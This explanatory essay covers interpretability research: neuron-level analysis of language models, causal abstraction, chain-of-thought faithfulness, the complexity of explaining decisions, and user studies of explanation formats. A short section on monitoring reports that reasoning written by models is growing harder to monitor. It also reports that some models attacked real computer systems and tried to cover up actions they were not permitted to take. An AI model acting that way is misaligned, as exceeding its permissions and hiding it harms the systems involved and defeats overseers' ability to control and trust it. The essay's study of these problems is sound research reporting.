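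According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks, for example, that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. He blames much of the remaining confusion in Inception v1 on flaws in its design. After he applied later improvements to the design, without changing the model's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer, where almost none had been interpretable before.

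For language models, Cammarata gives a rougher estimate. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Some apparent mixtures came from how a neuron developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

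The 90% depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation the researcher includes. Cammarata says so himself and calls the essay a working hypothesis. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more direct tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- **Silencing weak activations.** Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run, in the parts of the model that the team tested, raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.
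- **Predicting when a neuron fires.** Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulating a neuron.** The team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair.

The simulation is the most demanding of these tests because the description must be good enough to stand in for the neuron. Distinguishing relevant passages from random text is much easier. Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They found that most neurons have a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a separate role for "tornado".

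Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. The lens averages the effects of small changes over many positions in a text to produce one linear map for each layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

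One neuron in a Llama model fires for two inputs that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the output. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

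Readable neurons have practical uses too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and helped auditors find hidden behaviours.

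Critics doubt that any of this amounts to understanding a whole model. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because researchers can know what each neuron mainly does and still understand very little of how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

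Larger models are harder to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the Goodfire team's 2.9% limit on extra error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A reader of the largest model would therefore have far more neurons to understand. If the neurons behind one sum mostly differ from those behind the next, she would also have to start again for each example.

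### Does the network run this algorithm?

Naming the parts of a network doesn't explain how they work together. A researcher may suspect that the network follows a particular algorithm, such as "work out whether the patient smokes or is short of breath, then check the X-ray". Causal abstraction makes that claim precise by defining a mapping under which interventions on the network's activations match interventions on the simpler algorithm.

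Researchers usually test such a mapping with interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, copy the value of one variable from the second run into the first, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps where the output matches the prediction is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

Suppose the first patient has a positive X-ray but neither smokes nor is short of breath, and the second has a negative X-ray and smokes. The clinic refers neither of them. The algorithm's intermediate variable, "smokes or is short of breath", is false for the first patient and true for the second. If a researcher copies the second patient's value into the first patient's run, the algorithm recommends referral. In the network, she copies the second patient's value of A − B, which raises the first patient's total from 1 to 2, so the network also recommends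 referral.

There are eight kinds of patient and therefore 64 ordered pairs. Copying A − B gives the predicted decision in all 64. Suppose she mistakenly thinks unit A alone stores the variable. Copying only A gives the predicted decision in 54 of the 64 pairs, so a mistaken reading can still be 84% accurate. The mistake shows only in the failures. In one of them, a patient with a positive X-ray and both signs receives A from a patient who only smokes. The condition is true for both patients, so the algorithm still recommends referral. But A falls from 2 to 1 while B stays at 1, and the network's decision changes to no referral.

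The researcher could find A − B because it is a simple combination of activations. In larger networks, a program searches for a suitable combination. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the program can use any reversible mapping, however complicated, it can match any network to any algorithm perfectly, under conditions they consider fairly weak.

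Two of the conditions explain much of the result. Different inputs must produce different activations at each layer, and each layer must be able to produce every possible output. The first condition ensures that the activations still contain all the information in the input, so a powerful enough mapping can calculate the algorithm's variables itself. The second lets the mapping find activations after a swap that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The mapping therefore performs computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

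The clinic's network doesn't meet the first condition. A smoker who breathes normally and a breathless non-smoker both give A = 1 and B = 0, so no mapping from these two units could recover which sign the patient has. Large networks are more likely to meet the condition, because their activations are long lists of decimal numbers that will seldom be identical for two inputs.

Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained language models with random weights. These models could not do the name-completion task with Mary and John, but with non-linear mappings they still reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy for an algorithm that solves it. On a task about whether pairs of items are equal, random networks reached more than 80% on the same measure. A perfect score with an unrestricted mapping is therefore no evidence that a network runs the algorithm.

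Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem doesn't arise if the mapping has to be linear, which means that each of the algorithm's variables must correspond to weighted sums of activations, as A − B does. Most published work already has this restriction and relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks store concepts in this form. But growing evidence suggests that they store some concepts in other ways. A linear search could then miss an algorithm that the network does run, so success with a linear mapping is more informative than failure.

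Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be. But they found that the mapping needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, which suggests a useful control. Researchers could report the simplest mapping that works and try the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the trained network needs a much simpler mapping, the difference must come from something it learned.

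### Can researchers answer counterfactual questions about a network?

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's causal ladder to sort interpretability methods by the evidence they provide. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. At level 1, a researcher asks whether certain activations correlate with refusal. At level 2, she asks whether changing them makes refusal more common. At level 3, she takes one prompt that got the model to comply with a harmful request and asks what change in the model's activations would have made it refuse.

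By their account, people often draw level-3 conclusions from evidence at lower levels:

| Method | What people often conclude | What the evidence supports | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model represents the concept and computes with it. | A classifier can recover the concept from the activations. | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the model's one true set of concepts. | A few features at a time can rebuild the activations. | 1 |
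| Automated description | The feature stands for the concept in the description. | The description predicts when the feature is active in new texts. | 1 |
| Activation patching | This component is the mechanism. | Changing the component changes the output on the tested prompts. | 2 |
| Circuit tracing | This circuit is the key to the behaviour. | Switching off the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts. | 2 |
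| Interchange interventions | The network runs this algorithm. | Swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts on the tested pairs. | 2 |

Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about a model's internals remain largely unverifiable, which seems too strong for raw activations. The question about the breathless cancer patient was unanswerable because nobody could observe the same woman without cancer. But a researcher can rerun a language model on the same prompt, with the same weights and one activation changed. If the model picks words at random, the researcher can reuse the same random numbers.

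Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Would it have answered "Rome" if its activations at layer 5 had been those for "The Colosseum is in"? The network's code gives each activation as a function of earlier ones, and a full record of the run leaves no factors unobserved, so a researcher can make the change and read the answer without building a separate causal model. Joshi and colleagues object that patching alone lacks the structural causal model needed to work out the unobserved factors in this run and hold them fixed. However, they list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

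Their objection is much stronger when the question is about a concept. Suppose the clinic's network has referred a patient with a positive X-ray and both signs, so A is 2 and B is 1, and we ask whether it would have referred him if it hadn't registered that he smokes. If we give A and B the values they would have for a breathless non-smoker, 1 and 0, the total is 2 and the referral stands. If we instead remove smoking's contribution from A and leave B unchanged, the total is 1 and the network doesn't refer him. Both calculations are exact, and the phrase "hadn't registered that he smokes" doesn't determine which is right.

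The same uncertainty applies to questions about a language model, such as whether it would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful. A researcher first has to decide which activations amount to recognising harm, what values should replace them and what should stay the same, because running the program doesn't determine any of these.

Published claims often go further than the evidence. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of 186 claims to mean more than the methods support. They attribute this partly to loose terminology, since a verb such as "encodes" can describe either a correlation or a cause. Lin and Liu read ten well-known papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of those assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, so the count doesn't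 show how common the problem is.

### Written reasoning is not a trace

Most leading language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. The result looks like MYCIN's explanation of a diagnosis, but MYCIN stored the rules as its engine ran them and displayed them on request. A language model generates its written reasoning like the rest of its output, one word or part of a word at a time. Its computation consists of the activations that produce each word, and nothing guarantees that the written reasoning describes them.

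The text can still affect the answer, because the model takes what it has already written as input for the next word. On a long problem, the text can work like notes on paper. But the model also does a great deal of computation between words, and it may reach an answer without writing down what led to it.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Interventions can show that an explanation is unfaithful. Suppose a language model recommends referring a patient and cites only the positive X-ray. If the recommendation disappears when someone changes "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the file, the explanation left out a cause. A tester can also edit the model's written reasoning partway through. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been relying on the edited part. In Keppens's criminal-evidence tests, GPT-5.4 failed in a different way, giving a made-up reason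 for a wrong calculation.

Recent comparisons between models suggest that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

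Monitorability is how well someone can catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. It isn't quite the same as faithfulness, because reasoning that leaves out many steps can still reveal that a model is planning to break a rule, which may be all a monitor needs. Still, both reports suggest that a model that can solve harder problems without notes has less need to write down the steps a monitor would want to read.

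### From complete explanation to monitoring

The decline in monitorability is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. For years, the team's main aim was to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact, but this has proved difficult. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

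Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. Joshi and colleagues doubt that success on a test problem is enough. If researchers don't know why a method works, they can't predict when it will stop working.

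Anthropic also needs to investigate specific failures. Its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what information a model was using when it acted and what in the situation led to the action. They can look for evidence about one incident without explaining the rest of the network.

For monitoring, the team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools in its products, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

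## How hard is it to explain a single decision in each kind of system?

A patient who wants to know why a clinic referred him needs to know which of his findings mattered, not a list of activations. Suppose he has a positive X-ray, smokes and is short of breath. His doctor could give a sufficient reason, which names findings that were enough for the referral, or a contrastive reason, which names findings that would have had to differ for the clinic to send him home.

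### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Let f be the function that turns findings into a decision, x this patient's findings, and z the findings of any possible patient. For a set S of findings:

> S is a sufficient reason if f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x) for every z.
>
> S is a contrastive reason if f(z_S, x_rest) ≠ f(x) for at least one z.

Here (x_S, z_rest) is a made-up patient with x's values for the findings in S and z's values for the rest. A reason is minimal if removing any single finding would stop it from qualifying.

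This patient has two minimal sufficient reasons, {X-ray, smoker} and {X-ray, breath}. The X-ray alone isn't enough, because the clinic only refers people who have at least one of the other two signs. His minimal contrastive reasons are {X-ray} and {smoker, breath}. The decision would be reversed if the X-ray were negative, or if both of the other findings changed.

Every sufficient reason shares at least one finding with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, changing the findings in the contrastive reason could reverse the decision while the findings that guarantee it stayed the same, which is impossible. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe a formula called the complete reason, which contains both kinds. For this patient, it is the referral rule itself, "X-ray AND (smoker OR breath)". The two parts joined by AND are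 the contrastive reasons. Multiplying the formula out gives "(X-ray AND smoker) OR (X-ray AND breath)", and the two parts joined by OR are the sufficient reasons.

The rule, the Bayesian network and the threshold unit all give these same answers, because the definitions depend only on f. The Bayesian network can also refer a patient on smoking alone, but smoking isn't a sufficient reason, since a negative X-ray would reverse that decision. The chance that the referral would stand after the other two tests is 22%, which is the chance that his X-ray is positive. This is the same-decision probability, and for a sufficient reason it is always 100%. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) compares it with sufficient reasons.

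The reasons also depend on the clinic's cut-off. If the clinic raises the cut-off from 2% to 5% without changing the network, it no longer refers breathless non-smokers. The patient with all three signs then has one minimal sufficient reason, {X-ray, smoker}, and his shortness of breath no longer matters.

### How the cost depends on the form of the system

Trying every combination works for three findings but takes too long in larger systems, and how long a cleverer search takes depends on how the function is written down. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed counting one class of system as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if a computer can answer that question with less work in the worst case.

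Their results cover decision trees, threshold units and neural networks. The results for decision sets draw on later work, mainly *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025).

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Decision set | Threshold unit | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | easy | coNP-hard | easy | coNP-complete |
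| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k findings? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a contrastive reason with at most k findings? | easy | NP-hard | easy | NP-complete |
| If we fix some findings, how many of the possible patients get a referral? | easy | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In words, the labels mean:

- **Easy:** the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.
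- **NP:** a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.
- **coNP:** one counterexample quickly shows that the answer is no, but confirming a yes may mean ruling out every possible counterexample.
- **Σ₂ᵖ:** the hardest of these problems are thought to stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.
- **#P:** the task is to count solutions instead of finding one, which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

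A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it is also in the class itself. The claim that some classes are harder than others depends on standard assumptions that nobody has proved, such as P ≠ NP.

Much of the table follows from the two definitions. A tester can confirm a contrastive reason by changing the findings in it and running the system once, but to confirm a sufficient reason, she has to know that no combination of the remaining findings would change the decision.

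A decision tree makes that second check easy because a program can find which leaves (final decisions) remain reachable. To find a minimal sufficient reason for our patient, the program starts with all three findings and tries dropping them one at a time. Without shortness of breath, every reachable leaf is still a referral, so it drops that finding. It then can't drop either of the others, which leaves {X-ray, smoker}. To find a smallest contrastive reason, it counts how many of the patient's findings would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite decision. The "X-ray negative" leaf takes one change and the other takes two.

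Finding a *smallest* sufficient reason is harder because the order of removal affects the result. Shih and colleagues describe a program that admits students based on work experience, an entrance exam, grades and whether they are applying for the first time. For a student with all four in her favour, work experience and good grades are sufficient. But a search that drops work experience first must keep all of the other three. In a large tree there may be no quick way to tell which removals lead to the smallest reason.

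A threshold unit avoids this problem because its inputs have a fixed order of importance. For our patient, the X-ray contributes 2 and each other sign 1, and the total must reach 3. Taking the largest contributions first gives the X-ray and one other sign, which is a smallest sufficient reason. Removing the largest contributions first gives the X-ray alone, which is a smallest contrastive reason. But counting the patients who get a referral is hard for a threshold unit and easy for a tree, so neither form is better for every question. Barceló and colleagues also show that this difficulty comes from weights with many digits, so the count is quick with small whole numbers such as 2, 1 and 1.

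Decision sets do surprisingly badly for something so readable. Suppose a clinic has these two rules:

> Refer if the X-ray is positive AND the patient smokes.
>
> Refer if the X-ray is positive AND the patient does not smoke.

Together, the two rules guarantee referral after a positive X-ray, although neither does so alone. A program has to check that they leave no gap, and with hundreds of overlapping rules, this can be as hard as a difficult logic puzzle. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that even a minimal reason of either kind, which is easy to find in a tree, is hard to find in a decision set. They also give a fast method for finding contrastive reasons when both the rules and the reasons are short. Its running time grows with aᵏ, where a is the number of conditions in the longest rule and k is the number of findings to change. With five conditions and three changes, that factor is only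 125.

Combining simple systems can also make a decision hard to explain. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, show that when several trees or threshold units vote on a decision, finding a smallest sufficient reason is as hard as it is for a neural network. Explanation becomes intractable with just two threshold units but remains manageable with a small number of trees. Their proof also covers decision sets, which is the source of the Σ₂ᵖ entry in the table.

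The table measures computation relative to the size of the system as written. This makes questions about trees look easy, even though a tree can be far larger than an equivalent set of rules. Suppose a system groups 40 findings into 20 pairs and refers any patient who has both findings in at least one pair. Writing this as rules takes 20 short rules, but an equivalent decision tree needs more than a million leaves, because it needs a separate leaf for each of the 2²⁰ ways of having exactly one finding from each pair.

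### Reasons that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason must hold for every possible combination of the other findings, including combinations that no patient has. This can make the reasons very long in systems with many inputs. A looser definition requires only that the decision stay the same with at least a chosen probability.

For the patient with all three signs, a positive X-ray alone gives a 75% chance of referral if all combinations of the other findings are equally likely. In the toy network's population, the chance is 53%, because smoking and breathlessness are less common there. So this kind of reason is well defined only once someone has chosen a population.

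The looser version is also harder to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a proof that finding even a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard for a decision tree. Adding a finding can lower the probability. For a breathless non-smoker with a positive X-ray, if all combinations are equally likely, the X-ray alone gives a 75% chance of referral, but adding that he doesn't smoke lowers it to 50%. A program that drops one finding at a time can therefore get stuck, because removing two findings together might work even when removing either one alone doesn't.

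Bassan and colleagues found that the difficulty disappears for some questions about a system's decisions in general. Two patients picked at random from the eight equally likely kinds get the same decision 53% of the time. If they have the same X-ray result, this rises to 81%, and if they also match on smoking, to 87.5%. Matching on an extra finding never lowers this average, so dropping findings one at a time always ends at a minimal set. If the population is a fixed dataset, the method is fast for any system that itself runs quickly, including deep networks, because the program only has to run the system on the dataset and count. The guarantee covers only that dataset, and an average does little to explain one patient's referral. For a single decision by a deep network, the problem stays NP-hard even with a fixed dataset.

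### Compiling a Bayesian network into a decision diagram

A Bayesian network that makes yes-or-no decisions can be rewritten in a form that makes these questions easier. Shih and colleagues use a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that branches can rejoin. The 20 pairs of findings that need a million leaves in a tree need only 40 questions in a diagram. The method, called compilation, works as follows:

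1. Branch on one finding.
2. On each branch, update the probability of the outcome. This leaves a smaller classifier for the remaining findings.
3. Merge branches whose smaller classifiers would always make the same decisions.
4. Repeat with the next finding.

The referral network is small enough to compile by hand into the tree the nurse used. After a negative X-ray, no patient's probability of cancer exceeds 0.9%, so that branch ends in "do not refer". After a positive X-ray, every smoker's probability is at least 6.9%, so the branch for smokers ends in "refer". Only non-smokers with a positive X-ray need the question about breathing.

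Shih and colleagues compiled a naive Bayes classifier that guesses from 16 votes whether a member of the US Congress is a Republican. This is a simple Bayesian network in which party is the only parent of every vote. The compiled diagram had 630 nodes, compared with 65,536 possible voting records, and finding all the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision took about 0.02 seconds. One Republican's record had 30 such reasons, and the two shortest listed nine votes each. A person may find reasons this long too long to be useful, even though a computer can produce them quickly.

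Compiling a classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard in the worst case, even for naive Bayes, but a naive Bayes decision can be explained efficiently without the diagram. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that finds a minimal sufficient reason in little more time than it takes to sort the findings. This is possible because a naive Bayes classifier is equivalent to a threshold unit, which adds up weighted findings and compares the total with a cutoff.

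The referral network shows why. When the doctor knows all three findings, a positive X-ray instead of a negative one multiplies the odds of cancer by 36, smoking multiplies them by about 11, and shortness of breath by about 4.3. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, with weights of 5.2, 3.5 and 2.1, and turns the 2% cut-off into a threshold of 6.8. A positive X-ray plus either other sign reaches the threshold, but smoking and shortness of breath together do not.

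This shortcut doesn't always work for networks with more complicated graphs. Zhang and Darwiche tested a new compilation method on 554 problems from five networks of 54 to 223 variables. With a limit of four hours per problem, it solved 492, compared with 166 for the previous method. The older program took almost seven hours on a problem with 22 yes-or-no findings, and therefore about 4.2 million possible inputs. The new one took 30 seconds and produced a circuit of 2,453 nodes. Its worst-case running time is still exponential, but these figures are a better guide to ordinary use.

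Even after compilation, some explanations are hard to compute. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, prove that for a broad class of compiled systems, a program can list the shortest contrastive reasons efficiently, but finding even one shortest sufficient reason remains hard. The diagram also discards the probabilities. A patient with a 24.4% chance of cancer gets the same result as one with a 2.8% chance, so a doctor who wants to know the risk still needs the original network.

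When a system has more than two outcomes, the explanation of a result also depends on which other outcome it is compared with. Zhang and Darwiche describe a network that sorts patients into three types of disease. A patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate is classified as type 2. Changing his blood pressure to normal would take him out of type 2, but putting him in type 0 would take two changes, such as normal blood pressure and a negative scan.

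### What worst-case results leave out

A result such as "NP-complete for neural networks" means that some networks are hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues prove it by building networks that imitate difficult puzzles, but a network trained on patient records may not resemble them. The clinic's threshold unit and the small two-unit network are trivial to explain. Barceló and colleagues also prove, under a further assumption, that the smallest change is harder to find in much deeper networks, though this result is also about the worst case.

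They don't claim that their measure captures human understanding. A computer could quickly find a reason in a tree that no one could read, and a doctor might easily follow a decision set that takes a program a long time to search. Experiments are needed to determine whether short reasons help people.

### Counterfactual explanations for the people affected

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a simpler way to explain a system's output, called a counterfactual explanation. In its example, a bank tells a customer that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and that it would have approved him if his income had been £45,000.

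Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a different one. The bank wouldn't have to explain its algorithm or reveal trade secrets. They suggest keeping the changes small but giving people several alternatives, since a person may not be able to make the smallest change.

The smallest counterfactual, measured by the number of changed inputs, is a smallest contrastive reason with the new values filled in, so finding it is NP-hard for neural networks. However, a counterfactual doesn't have to be the smallest to be true, and running the system once is enough to check it.

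Wachter and colleagues say that these statements describe what the system "believes", which may be wrong. In their example, someone trusts a person because she is a Capricorn. It is true that he would trust her less if she had a different star sign, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty. The referral rule can produce equally odd statements. If the clinic turns away a non-smoker who has a positive X-ray but breathes normally, a correct explanation is that it would have referred him if he smoked. That might help him contest the policy, but taking up smoking to get a referral would be a terrible idea.

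### Changing an input on paper and acting in the world

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object to using counterfactual explanations as advice. "Recourse" here means the steps a person can take to reverse a decision. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank reaches only $200,000. By this formula alone, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

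But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so her balance is 0.3 × $75,000 plus $2,500 from other sources. If her salary rises to $85,000 and the $2,500 stays the same, her balance becomes $28,000, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 is exactly $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, and the original advice overstates the raise she needs by $15,000. In the loan example from Plečko and colleagues, the side effect worked against the applicant, who spent part of any extra income.

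Advice can also fail completely. Karimi and colleagues imagine a program that predicts rice yields and suggests planting at a higher altitude. If temperature, another input, falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, moving the field may not improve the predicted yield.

They prove that changing only the inputs named in a counterfactual explanation is, in general, guaranteed to work only if those inputs don't affect any others. They instead propose searching for the interventions that would change the decision with the least effort, using a structural causal model to work out the side effects. This requires knowing the full equations and having no hidden common causes, conditions a bank or clinic will rarely meet. Do-calculus can sometimes answer questions about average effects with less causal knowledge, but advice to one person depends on the effects in that person's case.

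In the referral example, the X-ray result affects no other finding, so it passes their test. Typing "negative" into the file is certain to cancel the referral, but it does not affect the cancer.

Smoking fails the test because it affects both other findings through cancer. Take the patient with all three signs again. On paper, changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" makes no difference, since his X-ray and breathing still justify the referral. If he had never smoked, though, he might not have had those signs. Assume that smoking never prevents cancer, that cancer never prevents either sign, and that there are no hidden common causes. The calculation then has three steps:

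1. The probability that he has cancer is 24.4%.
2. If he has it, the probability that he wouldn't have had it without smoking is 91%.
3. In that case, the probability that at least one of the two signs would have been missing is 90%.

Multiplying these gives a 20% chance that the clinic would not have referred him if he had never smoked, compared with zero on paper.

Suppose a smoker with a positive X-ray and normal breathing quits smoking, and the clinic updates his file. He immediately loses his referral under the rule, as the counterfactual explanation predicted. His probability of cancer is still about 6.9%, but the clinic now treats him like a lifelong non-smoker, whose probability would be 0.65%.

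## Which systems do people understand best in experiments?

Researchers have to watch people use a system to learn whether they understand it. Some experiments ask participants questions with right answers, such as what the system will predict for a particular patient. Others test whether people make better decisions with the system's help. Many only ask participants how clear or trustworthy they found an explanation. These measures can give different results, so a high clarity rating is weak evidence that people could use the explanation correctly.

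### Rules, trees and tables

A clinic could set out the referral rule as a decision table:

| X-ray | Smoker | Short of breath | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | either | either | no |
| positive | yes | either | yes |
| positive | no | yes | yes |
| positive | no | no | no |

Every patient matches exactly one row, so the reader doesn't have to combine rules or keep track of their order.

In an experiment on how easily people understand predictive models, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared tables like this with decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. An oblique rule has a weighted sum as its condition, like the threshold unit in the referral example. Business students used the four formats to answer questions about credit decisions. They answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and also voted them the easiest to use. A table,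 a tree and a set of rules can all express the same policy, so layout alone can affect how well people understand it.

Being able to predict a system's output doesn't always help people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of two or eight features, such as the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the inputs and the predicted price.

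The two-feature model fit the definition of simulatability well, and participants who saw its weights were best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other participants did. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct it, apparently because they had too much information to take in. These models were neither rules nor deep networks, but the same problem could occur with any system that people call transparent.

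In charts such as DARPA's, methods become steadily less explainable as they become more accurate. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, tested this assumption by asking users to rate the explainability of five types of model: linear regression, decision trees, support vector machines, ensembles (which combine several models) and deep networks. The ratings didn't form the expected smooth curve, and they depended partly on how complex the data were. The experiment measured how explainable the models seemed to users, and it didn't include Bayesian networks.

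### Reading a Bayesian network

In 2025, Babakov and colleagues gave 124 members of the public a short introduction to Bayesian networks and then a five-question quiz. Two of the questions were about the lung cancer network from the referral example. Only 65% of participants could pick out an example of a node, "Patient lives in a polluted area". Of the rest, 22 chose the probability that a patient has lung cancer, and 16 chose an arrow. Participants did better on the other technical questions. About 84% knew which way the arrow between smoking and cancer pointed, and 85% knew that an X-ray result could change the probabilities of its causes.

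A third of people misidentified the basic unit of a five-variable network immediately after a lesson on it. The quiz didn't ask them to calculate anything or explain how several findings combine. Babakov and colleagues describe the results as showing a good understanding of the basics, which may be fair for newcomers.

Nyberg and colleagues tested comprehension more thoroughly in an experiment that also happened to have 124 participants. All of them had passed a tutorial on a simple network about a car battery. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four interfaces, with 30 to 32 people in each group:

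- a standard display of the graph and its probabilities
- the display with a written explanation
- the display with colours and animations that show the effects of findings
- the display with both kinds of explanation

Participants then answered questions about two small networks. One was about an invented skin disease whose possible causes included visiting a beach and using a brand of sunscreen. The researchers made up both subjects and prepared two versions of each network with different correct answers, so common sense was of limited use.

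The table shows odds ratios, which compare the odds of answering correctly with each explanation to the odds with the standard display. For someone with a 50% chance of answering correctly with the standard display, an odds ratio of 2.7 means a 73% chance with the explanation, and an odds ratio of 13.5 means a 93% chance.

| What participants had to work out | Text | Visuals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
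| How much a finding changes the probability | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How one finding alters the effect of another | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| How strongly a finding acts along a particular path | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| What a new finding would do, using a path already explained | no clear gain | no clear gain | no clear gain |

The second row covers cases where two causes share an effect, the pattern behind explaining away. Explanations helped here too, though less than for questions about the effect of a single finding. Across the first three rows, they added 0.21 to 0.51 marks per question, where a correct answer earned one mark. Combining text and visuals was clearly better than visuals alone for the first type of question, and better than text alone for the third. The other comparisons between explanations were inconclusive.

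Participants could often answer the first three types of question by finding the relevant words or colours in the explanation. For example, the text might say that a finding "moderately increases" the probability of the disease, and one of the answer options would use the same phrase. The last type required inference. One question asked how learning that someone had eaten a brand of ice cream sold mainly at the beach would affect the probability of the disease. Participants had to work out that this person had probably visited the beach, and then use what they had learned about the path from the beach to the disease.

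None of the explanations detectably improved performance on these questions, though with only three questions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the gains in the first three rows may be partly because the answers were easy to look up. Doctors also need to look up answers, so this is useful, but it is different from learning how the network reasons.

The standard display may also have been at a disadvantage because participants couldn't inspect the probability tables or enter findings and watch the probabilities change, as they could in ordinary Bayesian network software. Even so, the scores suggest that people find these networks hard. Across all four groups, the median participant answered 62% of the questions about one network correctly and 52% about the other, even though participants had been trained and the weakest candidates had been excluded.

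### Clinical decisions with a Bayesian network

In a small trial, Suermondt and Cooper tested whether explanations from INSITE, which ranks findings by their influence and traces their effects, improve medical decisions. They gave ten surgical cases each to six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students. For each case, participants first wrote down their possible diagnoses without help, then consulted the ALARM network. Half of the cases included INSITE's explanations, which gave 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without.

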